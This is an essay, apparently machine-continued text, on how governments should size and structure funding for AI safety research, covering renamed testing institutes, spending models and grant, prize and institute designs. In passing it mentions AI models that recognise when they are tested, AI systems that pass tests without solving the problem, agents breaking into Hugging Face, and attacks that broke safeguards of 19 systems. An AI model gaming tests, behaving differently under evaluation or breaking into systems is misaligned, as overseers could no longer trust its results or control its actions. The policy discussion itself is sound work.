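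In the autumn of 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order initially gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one. But researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A grant for "Super Intelligence safety" could therefore pay for work on an ordinary chatbot, and policymakers who search for "artificial intelligence" may miss it.

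### The renamed institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and a related American consortium did so a year later. An official judging by the names might conclude that both governments had abandoned AI safety.

| Body | New name | Stated focus | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, 2025 | Weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Testing models and research on alignment |
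| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), 2025 | National security and serving as industry's main contact in government | Testing models before release |
| US AI Safety Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, 2026 | AI innovation and adoption | Some earlier work on measurement and evaluation |

The British change was mainly in emphasis. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

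The American institute's priorities changed more. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with developers to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. It now also helps the government follow international competition in AI. But by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons. That could leave less room for work on dangers nobody can yet demonstrate, including much alignment research.

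The consortium's new name also describes its work poorly. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), NIST wanted the name to reflect goals that now include innovation and adoption. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six groups that will do the work, including one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security.

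CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. More importantly, in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. Outside researchers can no longer learn from these publicly funded tests, and an official could not tell this from the centre's name or budget.

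### Testing institutes and company spending

A testing institute mainly does its own work, so its budget is a poor guide to how much money reaches researchers elsewhere. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives CAISSI's allocation as $10 million a year. If Congress doubled it, the centre could hire more testers, but a university group working on alignment theory might receive nothing. There is no clear documented case of a legislator confusing a testing budget with research funding, though the mistake would be easy to make. The British institute makes the distinction harder to see because it both tests models and funds outside research.

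Even comparisons of the two institutes' funding vary. Associated Press says the British institute's annual budget is about eight times that of the American centre, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money. The British settlement averages £60 million a year, about $80 million, which fits the Associated Press ratio. Neither ratio shows which country spends more on safety research, since both leave out ordinary science grants.

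Large private investment can mislead officials in another way. One British parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks. The parliamentarian was talking about corporate oversight, not research budgets, but an official who trusts boards to do this has little reason to ask whether the company spends enough on safety.

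Four technology companies planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026. An official who guessed that 1% of it went to safety would get $7.25 billion, about four times what philanthropic funders may commit this year.

### Technical advice from companies

Officials who want to check such assumptions often have to ask the companies, and few legislators have staff who could judge the answers.

Congress had more help when it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which was created in 1972 and wrote about 750 reports in the 23 years before Congress closed it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying last year, though on many subjects besides AI. A science and technology team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability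 Office, Congress's audit body, now does part of the old office's work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers the team better than nothing but not a full replacement.

Policymakers' lack of technical knowledge can affect their funding decisions. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress in 2025. The member didn't know that people can't readily interpret how a language model works. Someone who thinks engineers can already do this will see little point in a grant for interpretability research.

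It is harder to show that company advice has changed a legislator's mind. The POLITICO article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that after months of talks with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were really dangerous. The talks may have influenced him, but weak evidence of danger could also explain the doubts. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, said that before legislating he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Any earlier doubts didn't prevent Obernolte from acting, since he and Lori Trahan released a draft of almost 270 pages for governing frontier models in June 2026.

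Companies sometimes argue for public spending on safety. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money and support. But a company may give officials correct advice and still leave out whatever would hurt it. Independent experts can point out the omissions, but many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

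### Decisions before the evidence is complete

Better advice wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

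Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so waiting might not produce better evidence. An official who takes a test that finds no problems as proof that research is adequately funded could be relying on a test that researchers need money to improve.

Governments also set budgets on their own timetable. Britain announced four years of funding for its institute nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and added to it a year later. Money can also arrive faster than results. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until after 2030, and by then developers will have replaced today's models several times.

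The dilemma is less severe for research grants than for regulation. A three-year grant ends unless someone renews it, and its results can help legislators decide whether a rule would work. The main danger of funding research early is wasted money, plus any harm if the research speeds up dangerous capabilities.

### The argument that politics is the real shortage

Some advocates think the shortage of political will is more serious. García Martínez says strengthening and funding advocacy is an urgent priority, and cites an estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Her job is to brief lawmakers, so she has an interest in that conclusion.

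The head of another think tank has made a stronger version of the argument, while warning readers to discount it because the organisation does this kind of work. On this view, governments and companies already know of many useful measures but haven't adopted them. For example, experts have for years recommended screening synthetic DNA orders, yet governments have been slow to make it compulsory. More papers would do little to change that, but repeated meetings with officials might.

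The argument is convincing for measures that are ready to use, but weaker where legislators would demand something nobody knows how to do. A law could require developers to prove that a model isn't deceiving its testers, but if no reliable method exists, regulators would have to block every model or accept poor evidence. García Martínez herself calls research a necessary first step. The ratio she cites also compares advocates with governance researchers, so it doesn't show that technical research has enough money.

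Political support can grow faster than research. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement by February 2026, up from none in the autumn of 2024. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks another serious incident could make American politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. Research also needs to start before an incident, because scientists can't produce years of results in the weeks after one.

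The choice between funding advocacy and funding research is also mainly one for donors. A government would have little reason to pay outsiders to lobby it, but it can fund research and hire its own experts.

### Five questions about a funding announcement

Before using the figure in any announcement, an official should ask:

1. Which research will the money pay for? The answer should name the problems and give examples of projects, since "secure" or "trustworthy" in the title could mean almost anything.
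2. Who will receive it, and what will they do with it? An institute may use the money to test products, fund outside researchers or run an office, and the announcement should say how much goes to each.
3. How much new cash will the funder pay out each year? Computing credits, earlier promises and sums with no stated period belong on separate lines.
4. Would a company do the work anyway? If so, the announcement may add little research, however large the sum.
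5. Who supplied the figures and the technical advice, and who will check the spending? Officials should get a second opinion from someone who doesn't stand to gain, and ask when the funder will publish what it actually paid for.

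## How to decide how much public money is justified

A market failure can justify public spending, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend. Officials can set a budget in three ways. Break-even analysis shows how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost. An optimal-spending model finds the point at which another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than a dollar spent on anything else. An estimate of absorptive capacity shows how much new money the field could spend well in a given period. For the United States, these methods give answers ranging from nothing to more than $2 trillion a year.

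### Break-even analysis

The formula is short:

Required cut in probability = cost ÷ loss avoided

A $10 billion programme to prevent a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if it lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%, because it then avoids $10 billion of damage on average. The programme would cost about three times what the US government spent on all non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, by CSIS's count.

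| Disaster | Loss | Cut needed to justify $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failure in one industry | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| National economic disaster | $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| Global economic disaster | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Death of all 340 million Americans, at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 percentage points |

To break even, a $10 billion programme would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion failure by 10 percentage points. If the failure has only a 5% chance of happening, preventing it for certain is worth $5 billion, so the programme cannot break even on that failure alone.

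RAND, a policy research institute, published a study of this kind in March 2026. It used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be worth its cost under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). A RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger had applied similar reasoning the year before to disasters ranging from industrial accidents to human extinction.

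The calculation should include benefits other than preventing disaster, because safer AI can be worth money even if no disaster was coming. If a $10 billion programme also brought $4 billion of other gains, perhaps because hospitals adopted tools they would otherwise have distrusted, it would need to cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.6 percentage points, rather than 1, to cover its cost. Displacement makes the spending harder to justify. If half the money paid for work that companies would have done anyway, the other half would have to produce the whole cut.

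Frequent small accidents can justify a programme too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that complex AI systems may produce damaging accidents fairly regularly, and argues that countries which cope well with them could gain more from AI than the country that wins the race to develop it. If such accidents cost $5 billion each and happened four times a year, they would cost $200 billion over ten years, so a $10 billion programme would break even by preventing one in 20. Officials could also check whether the programme was working, which they can't do for a disaster that has never happened.

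Much of what Jackson recommends isn't research, though. For example, he wants companies to limit how fast an AI agent can place orders, and infrastructure operators to keep manual systems as a backup. If those measures prevent the same accidents for less, they should get the money. Coefficient Giving and Longview helped fund this work, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

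### An optimal-spending model

Break-even analysis tests a budget that someone has already proposed. To find the best budget, an economist has to put a value on safety and estimate how much of it each dollar buys.

Governments already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* illustrates this with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If an airbag cost $500 and lowered the buyer's risk of dying by 1 in 20,000, 20,000 buyers would pay $10 million to prevent one death. US agencies use a value of about $10 million per life when they write safety rules.

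In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied a value of $10 million per life to AI risk. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would justify spending roughly 5–10% of income a year if the money removed the risk completely.

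Because it probably wouldn't, Jones built a model in which a single risk of extinction either comes true or doesn't at the end of ten years. Until then, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk:

Remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α is how quickly spending works. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it, so no amount would bring the risk below 0.5%. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

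On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
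| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

The ideal budget depends most on the starting risk and the share of it that spending can remove. Moving either from its lower to its higher value changes the budget by about 15 percentage points. More effective spending can reduce the ideal budget, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk. These results count only people alive today. Also counting one future generation of the same size raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

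Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, but Platypus Economics notes that he wrote the paper before the move.

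### Ten years of costs

The baseline answer fails a break-even test. Someone with an income of $85,000 who paid 15.8% of it for ten years would pay about $134,000. Their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, which is still less than they paid.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats income and spending as ten-year totals, so the comparison counts ten years of spending as if it were one. Counting all ten years has the same effect in his equation as dividing the starting risk by ten, so his published answer for a given risk is the corrected answer for a risk ten times as high.

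| Starting risk | Share of GDP as published | Share with all ten years counted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not given | 15.8% |

With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Large budgets can still be justified, but only if the risk is much higher than the 1% in the paper's summary. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates applied to the coming decade, they would support spending 8–16% of GDP. But the researchers weren't estimating the risk for the next ten years alone, so their answers probably overstate the risk for that period.

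The averages from the random runs and the claim that 1% of GDP is justified in most cases have the same flaw. An official shouldn't quote either until someone has recalculated it.

The result covers all spending that lowers the risk, including company spending and protection against misuse, so it is not a budget for public research either. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 has a similar limit. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a 0.3% mortality risk, but most of that cost came from people staying at home and businesses closing, and he concedes there is little reason to think the amount was right.

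### What a dollar of research achieves

A serious objection to both methods, and the main one, is that nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones has no data on this. In his random runs, he assumes that spending a year's GDP is equally likely to remove any share of the removable risk between 0% and 99%. This implies only about a 1% chance that spending that much would remove less than 1% of the removable risk. Someone who thinks alignment research may fail would assign a much higher probability to shares near zero.

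The returns to the first few grants matter even more for a real budget. On Jones's curve, the first $10 billion works barely better than the hundredth. In a small field the best projects may be much better than the rest, and a funder can pick them first. His paper also has a rougher calculation that fits this picture, in which 1% more spending always lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level:

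0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The 180 is the value of a life divided by yearly consumption per person, which is about $56,000. Counting ten years of costs lowers the answer to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. For the same 1% risk, the corrected budget is either nothing or about $56 billion a year, depending on how quickly the returns fall.

Asking experts to estimate the effect of public money directly can't settle how much is justified. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain. It draws on a Delphi study of 24 American experts, a method in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. This is a sensible way to find promising measures, but agreement among 24 people doesn't measure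 risk.

Researchers can measure effects on failures that already happen. They could repeat the attacks from the 2025 competition, which broke the safeguards of 19 AI systems, against a new defence and count how many still succeed. Getting from there to the probability of a disaster takes judgement, but an official can divide that judgement into parts and question each one. These numbers are invented:

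| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 trillion attack that uses AI | 1% |
| Share of such attacks that depend on breaking a model's safeguards | One third |
| Share of those that a better defence would stop | One half |
| Chance that the research produces this defence and developers adopt it | One tenth |

Multiplying these estimates gives a cut of about 0.017 percentage points, which makes the project worth up to $167 million. A sceptic who puts the chance of the last step at 1 in 1,000 would value it at up to $1.7 million. The two sides can then see that they disagree about the last step, and can check how often similar projects have produced something that developers use.

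A programme can also pass the break-even test but still be a poor use of money. A reader made this point in reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper (an "OOM" is a factor of ten). The reader wrote that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life used in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was following the ordinary rules of government analysis, which count a country's own citizens. That answer is fair for a transport or science ministry, which can't spend its budget on health care abroad. A foreign aid ministry can, so it should compare AI safety research with this cheaper way of saving lives.

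### How much the field can absorb

Even a government that accepted the highest figure couldn't spend that much well next year, because the field would first need enough researchers, people to train them, and computers.

Applicant numbers suggest that there is no shortage of people interested in the field. More than 3,700 people applied for one policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied for policy work, not laboratory research, and the number doesn't show how many could have done the job. A better measure of how much more money could be well spent is the total value of proposals that reviewers rated worth funding but a funder turned down for lack of money. Science agencies have records of these proposals. If an agency had 60 of them averaging $500,000, it could spend another $30 million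 without lowering its standards.

Hiring is slower than grant-making. McAleese's count of technical safety researchers took three years to double, and part of that increase came from a longer list of organisations, though a single group such as FAR.AI can plan to double in one year. Coefficient was prepared to give Resolution $160 million but made up to $52 million of it depend partly on how well Resolution hires, which suggests that Coefficient wasn't sure how fast the group could grow.

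The supply of supervisors also limits how many newcomers the field can train. Suppose the field has 1,000 technical researchers, and 250 of them can each supervise two newcomers a year. The field could then train 500 newcomers a year, who would cost $300 million a year at $600,000 each for pay and computing. The real limit could be higher, because experienced engineers and professors from other parts of AI would need less training. Nobody has measured how many supervisors the field has.

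Public money also has to compete with philanthropy for the same people. Philanthropic funders may commit roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, which is between $1.5 million and $3 million per technical researcher, depending on whether there are 1,200 or 604 of them. The amount each researcher has to spend in a year is lower, because some commitments run for several years and many pay for policy work. Still, the comparison suggests that a government offering higher salaries to the same few hundred people could raise the cost of research without producing much more of it.

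Money for computing can be spent faster. At $2.50 per chip per hour, $100 million would rent about 4,600 chips for a year. Academics could use some of them immediately, because many have only a few chips now. The rest would go unused unless research groups also had engineers.

### Research done by AI systems

AI systems that do research could ease the shortage of researchers. In 2026, automated researchers at Anthropic mitigated ten target alignment failures. If such systems can take over much of the experimental work, a funder could get more research by paying for computing, without waiting years for students to graduate.

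A researcher who costs $600,000 a year, half of it for computing, might instead direct AI systems that use $3 million of computing a year. A thousand such researchers could then absorb $3.3 billion a year instead of $600 million.

Ten successes are weak evidence that this will happen throughout the field. People have already identified a target failure, and it is easier to fix when a test shows whether the fix worked. The failures that worry alignment researchers most may be ones nobody has noticed or can yet measure. AI systems also sometimes pass a test without solving the problem, so people would have to check the results. The shortage might shift from researchers who run experiments to researchers who can judge whether the results are meaningful.

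Access to frontier models would also matter more. A university can't run automated researchers at Anthropic's scale without paying to use a frontier model from one of the companies it may want to study. For now, a government could hold back part of its computing money until outside groups have reproduced results like Anthropic's on problems they chose themselves.

### Choosing a first-year budget

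| Method | Main assumptions | Budget for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal spending, Jones's average as published | Values drawn at random | About $2.5 trillion a year |
| Optimal spending, Jones's minimum | 1% of GDP | $310 billion a year |
| Jones's rough calculation, with ten years of costs | 1% risk | About $56 billion a year |
| Jones's baseline, with ten years of costs | 1% risk | Nothing |
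| Break-even | A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of a $1 trillion loss | Up to $1 billion in total |
| Absorptive capacity | 500 new researchers at $600,000 each | $300 million a year |

The largest figure is more than 8,000 times the one for absorptive capacity. If the field can use only $300 million more, an official can set next year's budget without settling whether the ideal is $56 billion or $2.5 trillion. The ideal amount does affect how much to invest in training people for later years.

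The gap between ideal and actual spending is also easy to exaggerate. Impatient_Longtermist compared Jones's range with spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. But Coefficient alone committed $168 million for that year, and the $100 million figure leaves out companies' own research. Jones's minimum is about 170 times the $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders may commit in 2026, and that total excludes spending by companies and governments.

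Suppose an American official asks the science agencies what they could use and finds $100 million of good proposals without funding, $100 million of computing for projects that reviewers have approved, and $50 million of places for new researchers. To break even, the $250 million programme would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. The official can test whether that is plausible with a chain of estimates like the one above, and drop the parts of the programme that depend on an implausible step.

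A budget of $250 million would be about 33 times the public money that the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded in an average year, but about 8% of federal non-defence AI research spending in fiscal 2025. New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has proposed spending $1.5 billion over five years, an average of $300 million a year, on "neuro-symbolic" systems alone, for uses where failure is dangerous. These systems combine machine learning with explicit rules and logic. Putting the whole budget into one approach would be a mistake while nobody knows which will work.

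People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on some spending. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends measures meant to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own development and the feared dangers don't appear. Better tests of whether an AI system is reliable would meet that standard, since hospitals and banks need them anyway. Pure alignment theory might not, because the case for it depends more on the chance of a catastrophe.

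If the danger turns out to be small, the government will have wasted at most $250 million, but if it waits, it could lose years of training that it can't make up by spending more later.

Before the first grants go out, the official should decide what would change the second year's budget. Good proposals that still go unfunded are a reason to raise the budget. Vacancies that stay open for months, or salaries that rise faster than the number of researchers, are a reason to hold it steady and spend more of it on training.

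## How governments can fund the research directly

A government can pay for safety research through competitive grants, a public institute, a mission programme, prizes, or a fund shared with companies and charities. These differ mainly in who chooses the research and when researchers get the money. A grant agency lets researchers propose the work and pays them while they do it, but a prize pays only after somebody succeeds.

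### Competitive grants

To award grants, a government agency publishes a call for proposals, has outside experts score them, and funds the best ones until the money runs out. Grants suit problems such as alignment theory, where nobody knows which approach will work, so it helps to have many groups trying different ones. They also reach university researchers who don't know any donors.

Some safety grants are small. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects that received British systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each, so the whole round cost at most £4 million. A £200,000 grant can pay a small team for about a year, long enough to find out whether an idea deserves more funding.

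American agencies have also made larger awards that a university group then divides up. The NSF and NIST gave $20 million to TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI run by four universities. In August 2026, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five projects (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One team will study how people react when AI fails, and another will design a certificate course in AI for public health workers. Both may be useful, but counting the whole $20 million as safety research would overstate the funding for it.

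Competitions with very low odds waste a lot of researchers' time. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that in the US defence department's 2026 competition for university research teams, 451 teams sent short outlines, 74 wrote full proposals and 20 won. Asking for outlines first spared 377 teams from writing a full proposal. But reviewers who can accept only one idea in 23 may favour those that nobody objects to and miss unusual approaches. The awards average $7.5 million over five years. The programme has run since 1985 and has helped to produce new fuel cells and better X-ray imaging, though these results took time.

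Fast grants avoid some of this by letting agency staff decide on small sums themselves. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends them for safety research and cites an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results. That rate is hard to judge without the same figure for ordinary grants.

### Public institutes

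A government can also hire researchers and set their agenda itself. This approach suits work that needs classified information or early access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 models, is the best-established example.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes something similar for the United States. The plan would enlarge the existing testing centre into "CAISI+", with $67–155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. That is roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, close to the British ratio. Between 40% and 60% of all staff would work on research, and 25–35% would work on security, including simulated attacks on models.

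Setting up the centre would cost another $155–275 million. Some tests require a model's weights, and a government that holds the weights has to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing them. The proposal therefore includes a computing facility cut off from outside networks, and suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough for it. Renting that many chips at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $2.8–11.2 million a year, so most of the setup money would probably go on security, buildings and other equipment.

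Institutes often fail because urgent work displaces research. A minister who needs a quick answer on whether a new model is dangerous will take people away from a three-year project. Institutes are also vulnerable to political control. In June 2026, the US administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments. A separate research budget and a legal right to publish would help with both problems. The Federation of American Scientists also wants Congress's audit office to review the centre after three years and the National Academies to study its science.

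### Mission programmes

In a mission programme, an agency appoints a director who sets a technical goal, chooses teams to work on parts of it, and can end projects that aren't helping. This suits problems where several groups have to build pieces that fit together, since separate grants might produce pieces that are good individually but incompatible.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. Its theory teams are developing mathematical languages for describing part of the world, stating what counts as safe there, and proving that a controller will meet that standard. For example, an engineer might describe a power grid and specify safe voltages. An AI system would then submit a controller with a proof that it keeps the grid within those limits, and a computer could check the proof quickly. But if the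 engineer's description left out a faulty cable, the real grid could still exceed those limits despite the proof.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the theory projects as closed and 11 as active. Some of the closed teams may have finished their work. The teams intend to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, so officials can check for a specific result. But a finished definition wouldn't show that the method works on a frontier model. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to check critical infrastructure, and its open call is for cybersecurity, so some of its money may be better classified as funding for protection than for safety research.

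In the United States, AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA and the NSF developed the programme after the White House's AI Action Plan called for one. The defence department gives its size as $40 million, without specifying the period, in a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*.

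The AI Forge website sets out the selection process:

1. Each university may submit one short proposal in a funding cycle.
2. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day, then chooses the winners.
3. The winners negotiate a contract with Riverside Research, which administers the awards.
4. They work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

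Each project in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million, with computing budgeted separately. At that maximum, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects before computing and administration. The site listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026, but no active projects or published results.

One strength of AI Forge's design is that teams have to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so outsiders can use and check it. DARPA (2026) also intends the research to complement companies' work, and to make its research directions low-risk enough that frontier developers will invest in them too. The second cycle, described in AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds AI assurance. One of its challenges is how people can verify scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

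The timetable suits universities less well. Twelve months is a fraction of the length of a doctorate, and a professor may need several months to recruit students. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and foreign researchers need approval to take part, which may exclude many of the best-qualified researchers. AI Forge also lacks the main advantage of a mission programme, a single director who can change course quickly, because a council makes the decisions.

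A director brings a different risk, because they may spend the whole budget on the wrong approach. Governments can limit the damage by running competing programmes, as DARPA does to some extent. In February 2026, DARPA launched CLARA, which combines machine learning with formal reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

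### Prizes

A prize works best when judges can measure success and the government doesn't mind how a team achieves it. DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles, so DARPA kept the prize money. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million.

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would offer prizes for safety research. Senators Maggie Hassan (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced it on 3 December 2025. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 270 days to start at least one competition on interpretability and one on resisting attacks.

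The interpretability judges would consider whether an entry advances widely applicable principles, helps in high-risk uses, and is likely to become a standard. Reasonable judges could disagree about all three. Robustness is easier to score, because organizers can have attackers target each model and count how often they succeed. The bill sensibly calls for models that are capable as well as robust, since a model that refused every request could otherwise win.

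The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Fiscal 2026 has already ended. The funding clause also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it covers the cost of carrying out "this section" but is the only thing in that section.

Teams competing for prizes usually have to pay their own costs and may get nothing back. A company with spare chips can afford that, but a university group with four GPUs often can't. The bill doesn't promise contestants computing time or access to frontier models. A government could give promising entrants small grants up front, or lend them computing time.

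### Shared funds

Companies, charities and governments can put money into one fund and choose projects together. This suits research that would help all of them but that none wants to pay for alone, such as a better way to detect deception. Applicants also fill in one form instead of several.

Britain's Alignment Project is the leading example of direct government funding. The AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By 20 February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million (21%) from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others also support it. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, just under seven months after the launch.

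Researchers can receive up to £1 million each, and the average is about £450,000 if all £27 million went to those 60 projects. The AI Security Institute says on the fund's website that the first round awarded over £27 million, although the February announcement described the sum as money the fund would make available. DIGIT also reported an offer of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, along with venture capital from private investors. The £27 million may or may not include the credits, which matters when adding the fund to a total.

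It is too early to judge the research. The fund has raised money well, growing by 80% in seven months, but it is still small next to the largest philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving may give more than four times the fund's total to Resolution alone. Geoffrey Irving, who helped promote the fund as the institute's chief scientist, left to lead Resolution.

Shared funds tend to fail when a large contributor influences which projects win. A company might quietly discourage work that would embarrass it, or researchers might avoid such work because they expect the company to object. The government should choose the reviewers, publish the selection rules, and make sure contributors can't delay a paper. It also needs a plan in case a contributor leaves. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would fund about 12 fewer grants of average size.

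### Proposals in the United States

Kraprayoon's memo for the Federation of American Scientists combines several of these instruments. It prioritises three kinds of research because companies are likely to neglect them: understanding unexpected behaviour in large models, protecting AI hardware and infrastructure, and making AI agents safe when they interact.

The memo proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would supply models and computing credits and keep full commercial rights to the results. AI Forge now has the same two lead agencies but requires open licences, which are better for the public and may be less attractive to companies.

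Kraprayoon also wants a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. It would support doctoral students and recent graduates, and train other researchers to manage fast grants. A pilot could start at $5–10 million. To pay for the wider plan, agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. That would be $165–330 million a year of the $3.3 billion that CSIS counts in federal non-defence research.

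The U.S. *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would give the testing centre a basis in law and set up shared facilities for testing AI systems. It would also allow, but not require, the White House science office to run "grand challenge" prizes. The possible subjects include interpretability, control and robustness, but also ship navigation and detecting fentanyl at the border, so the prizes could run for years without funding any safety research. However, the science office would have to publish a clear target and a way to check success for each challenge, which S. 3336 doesn't require.

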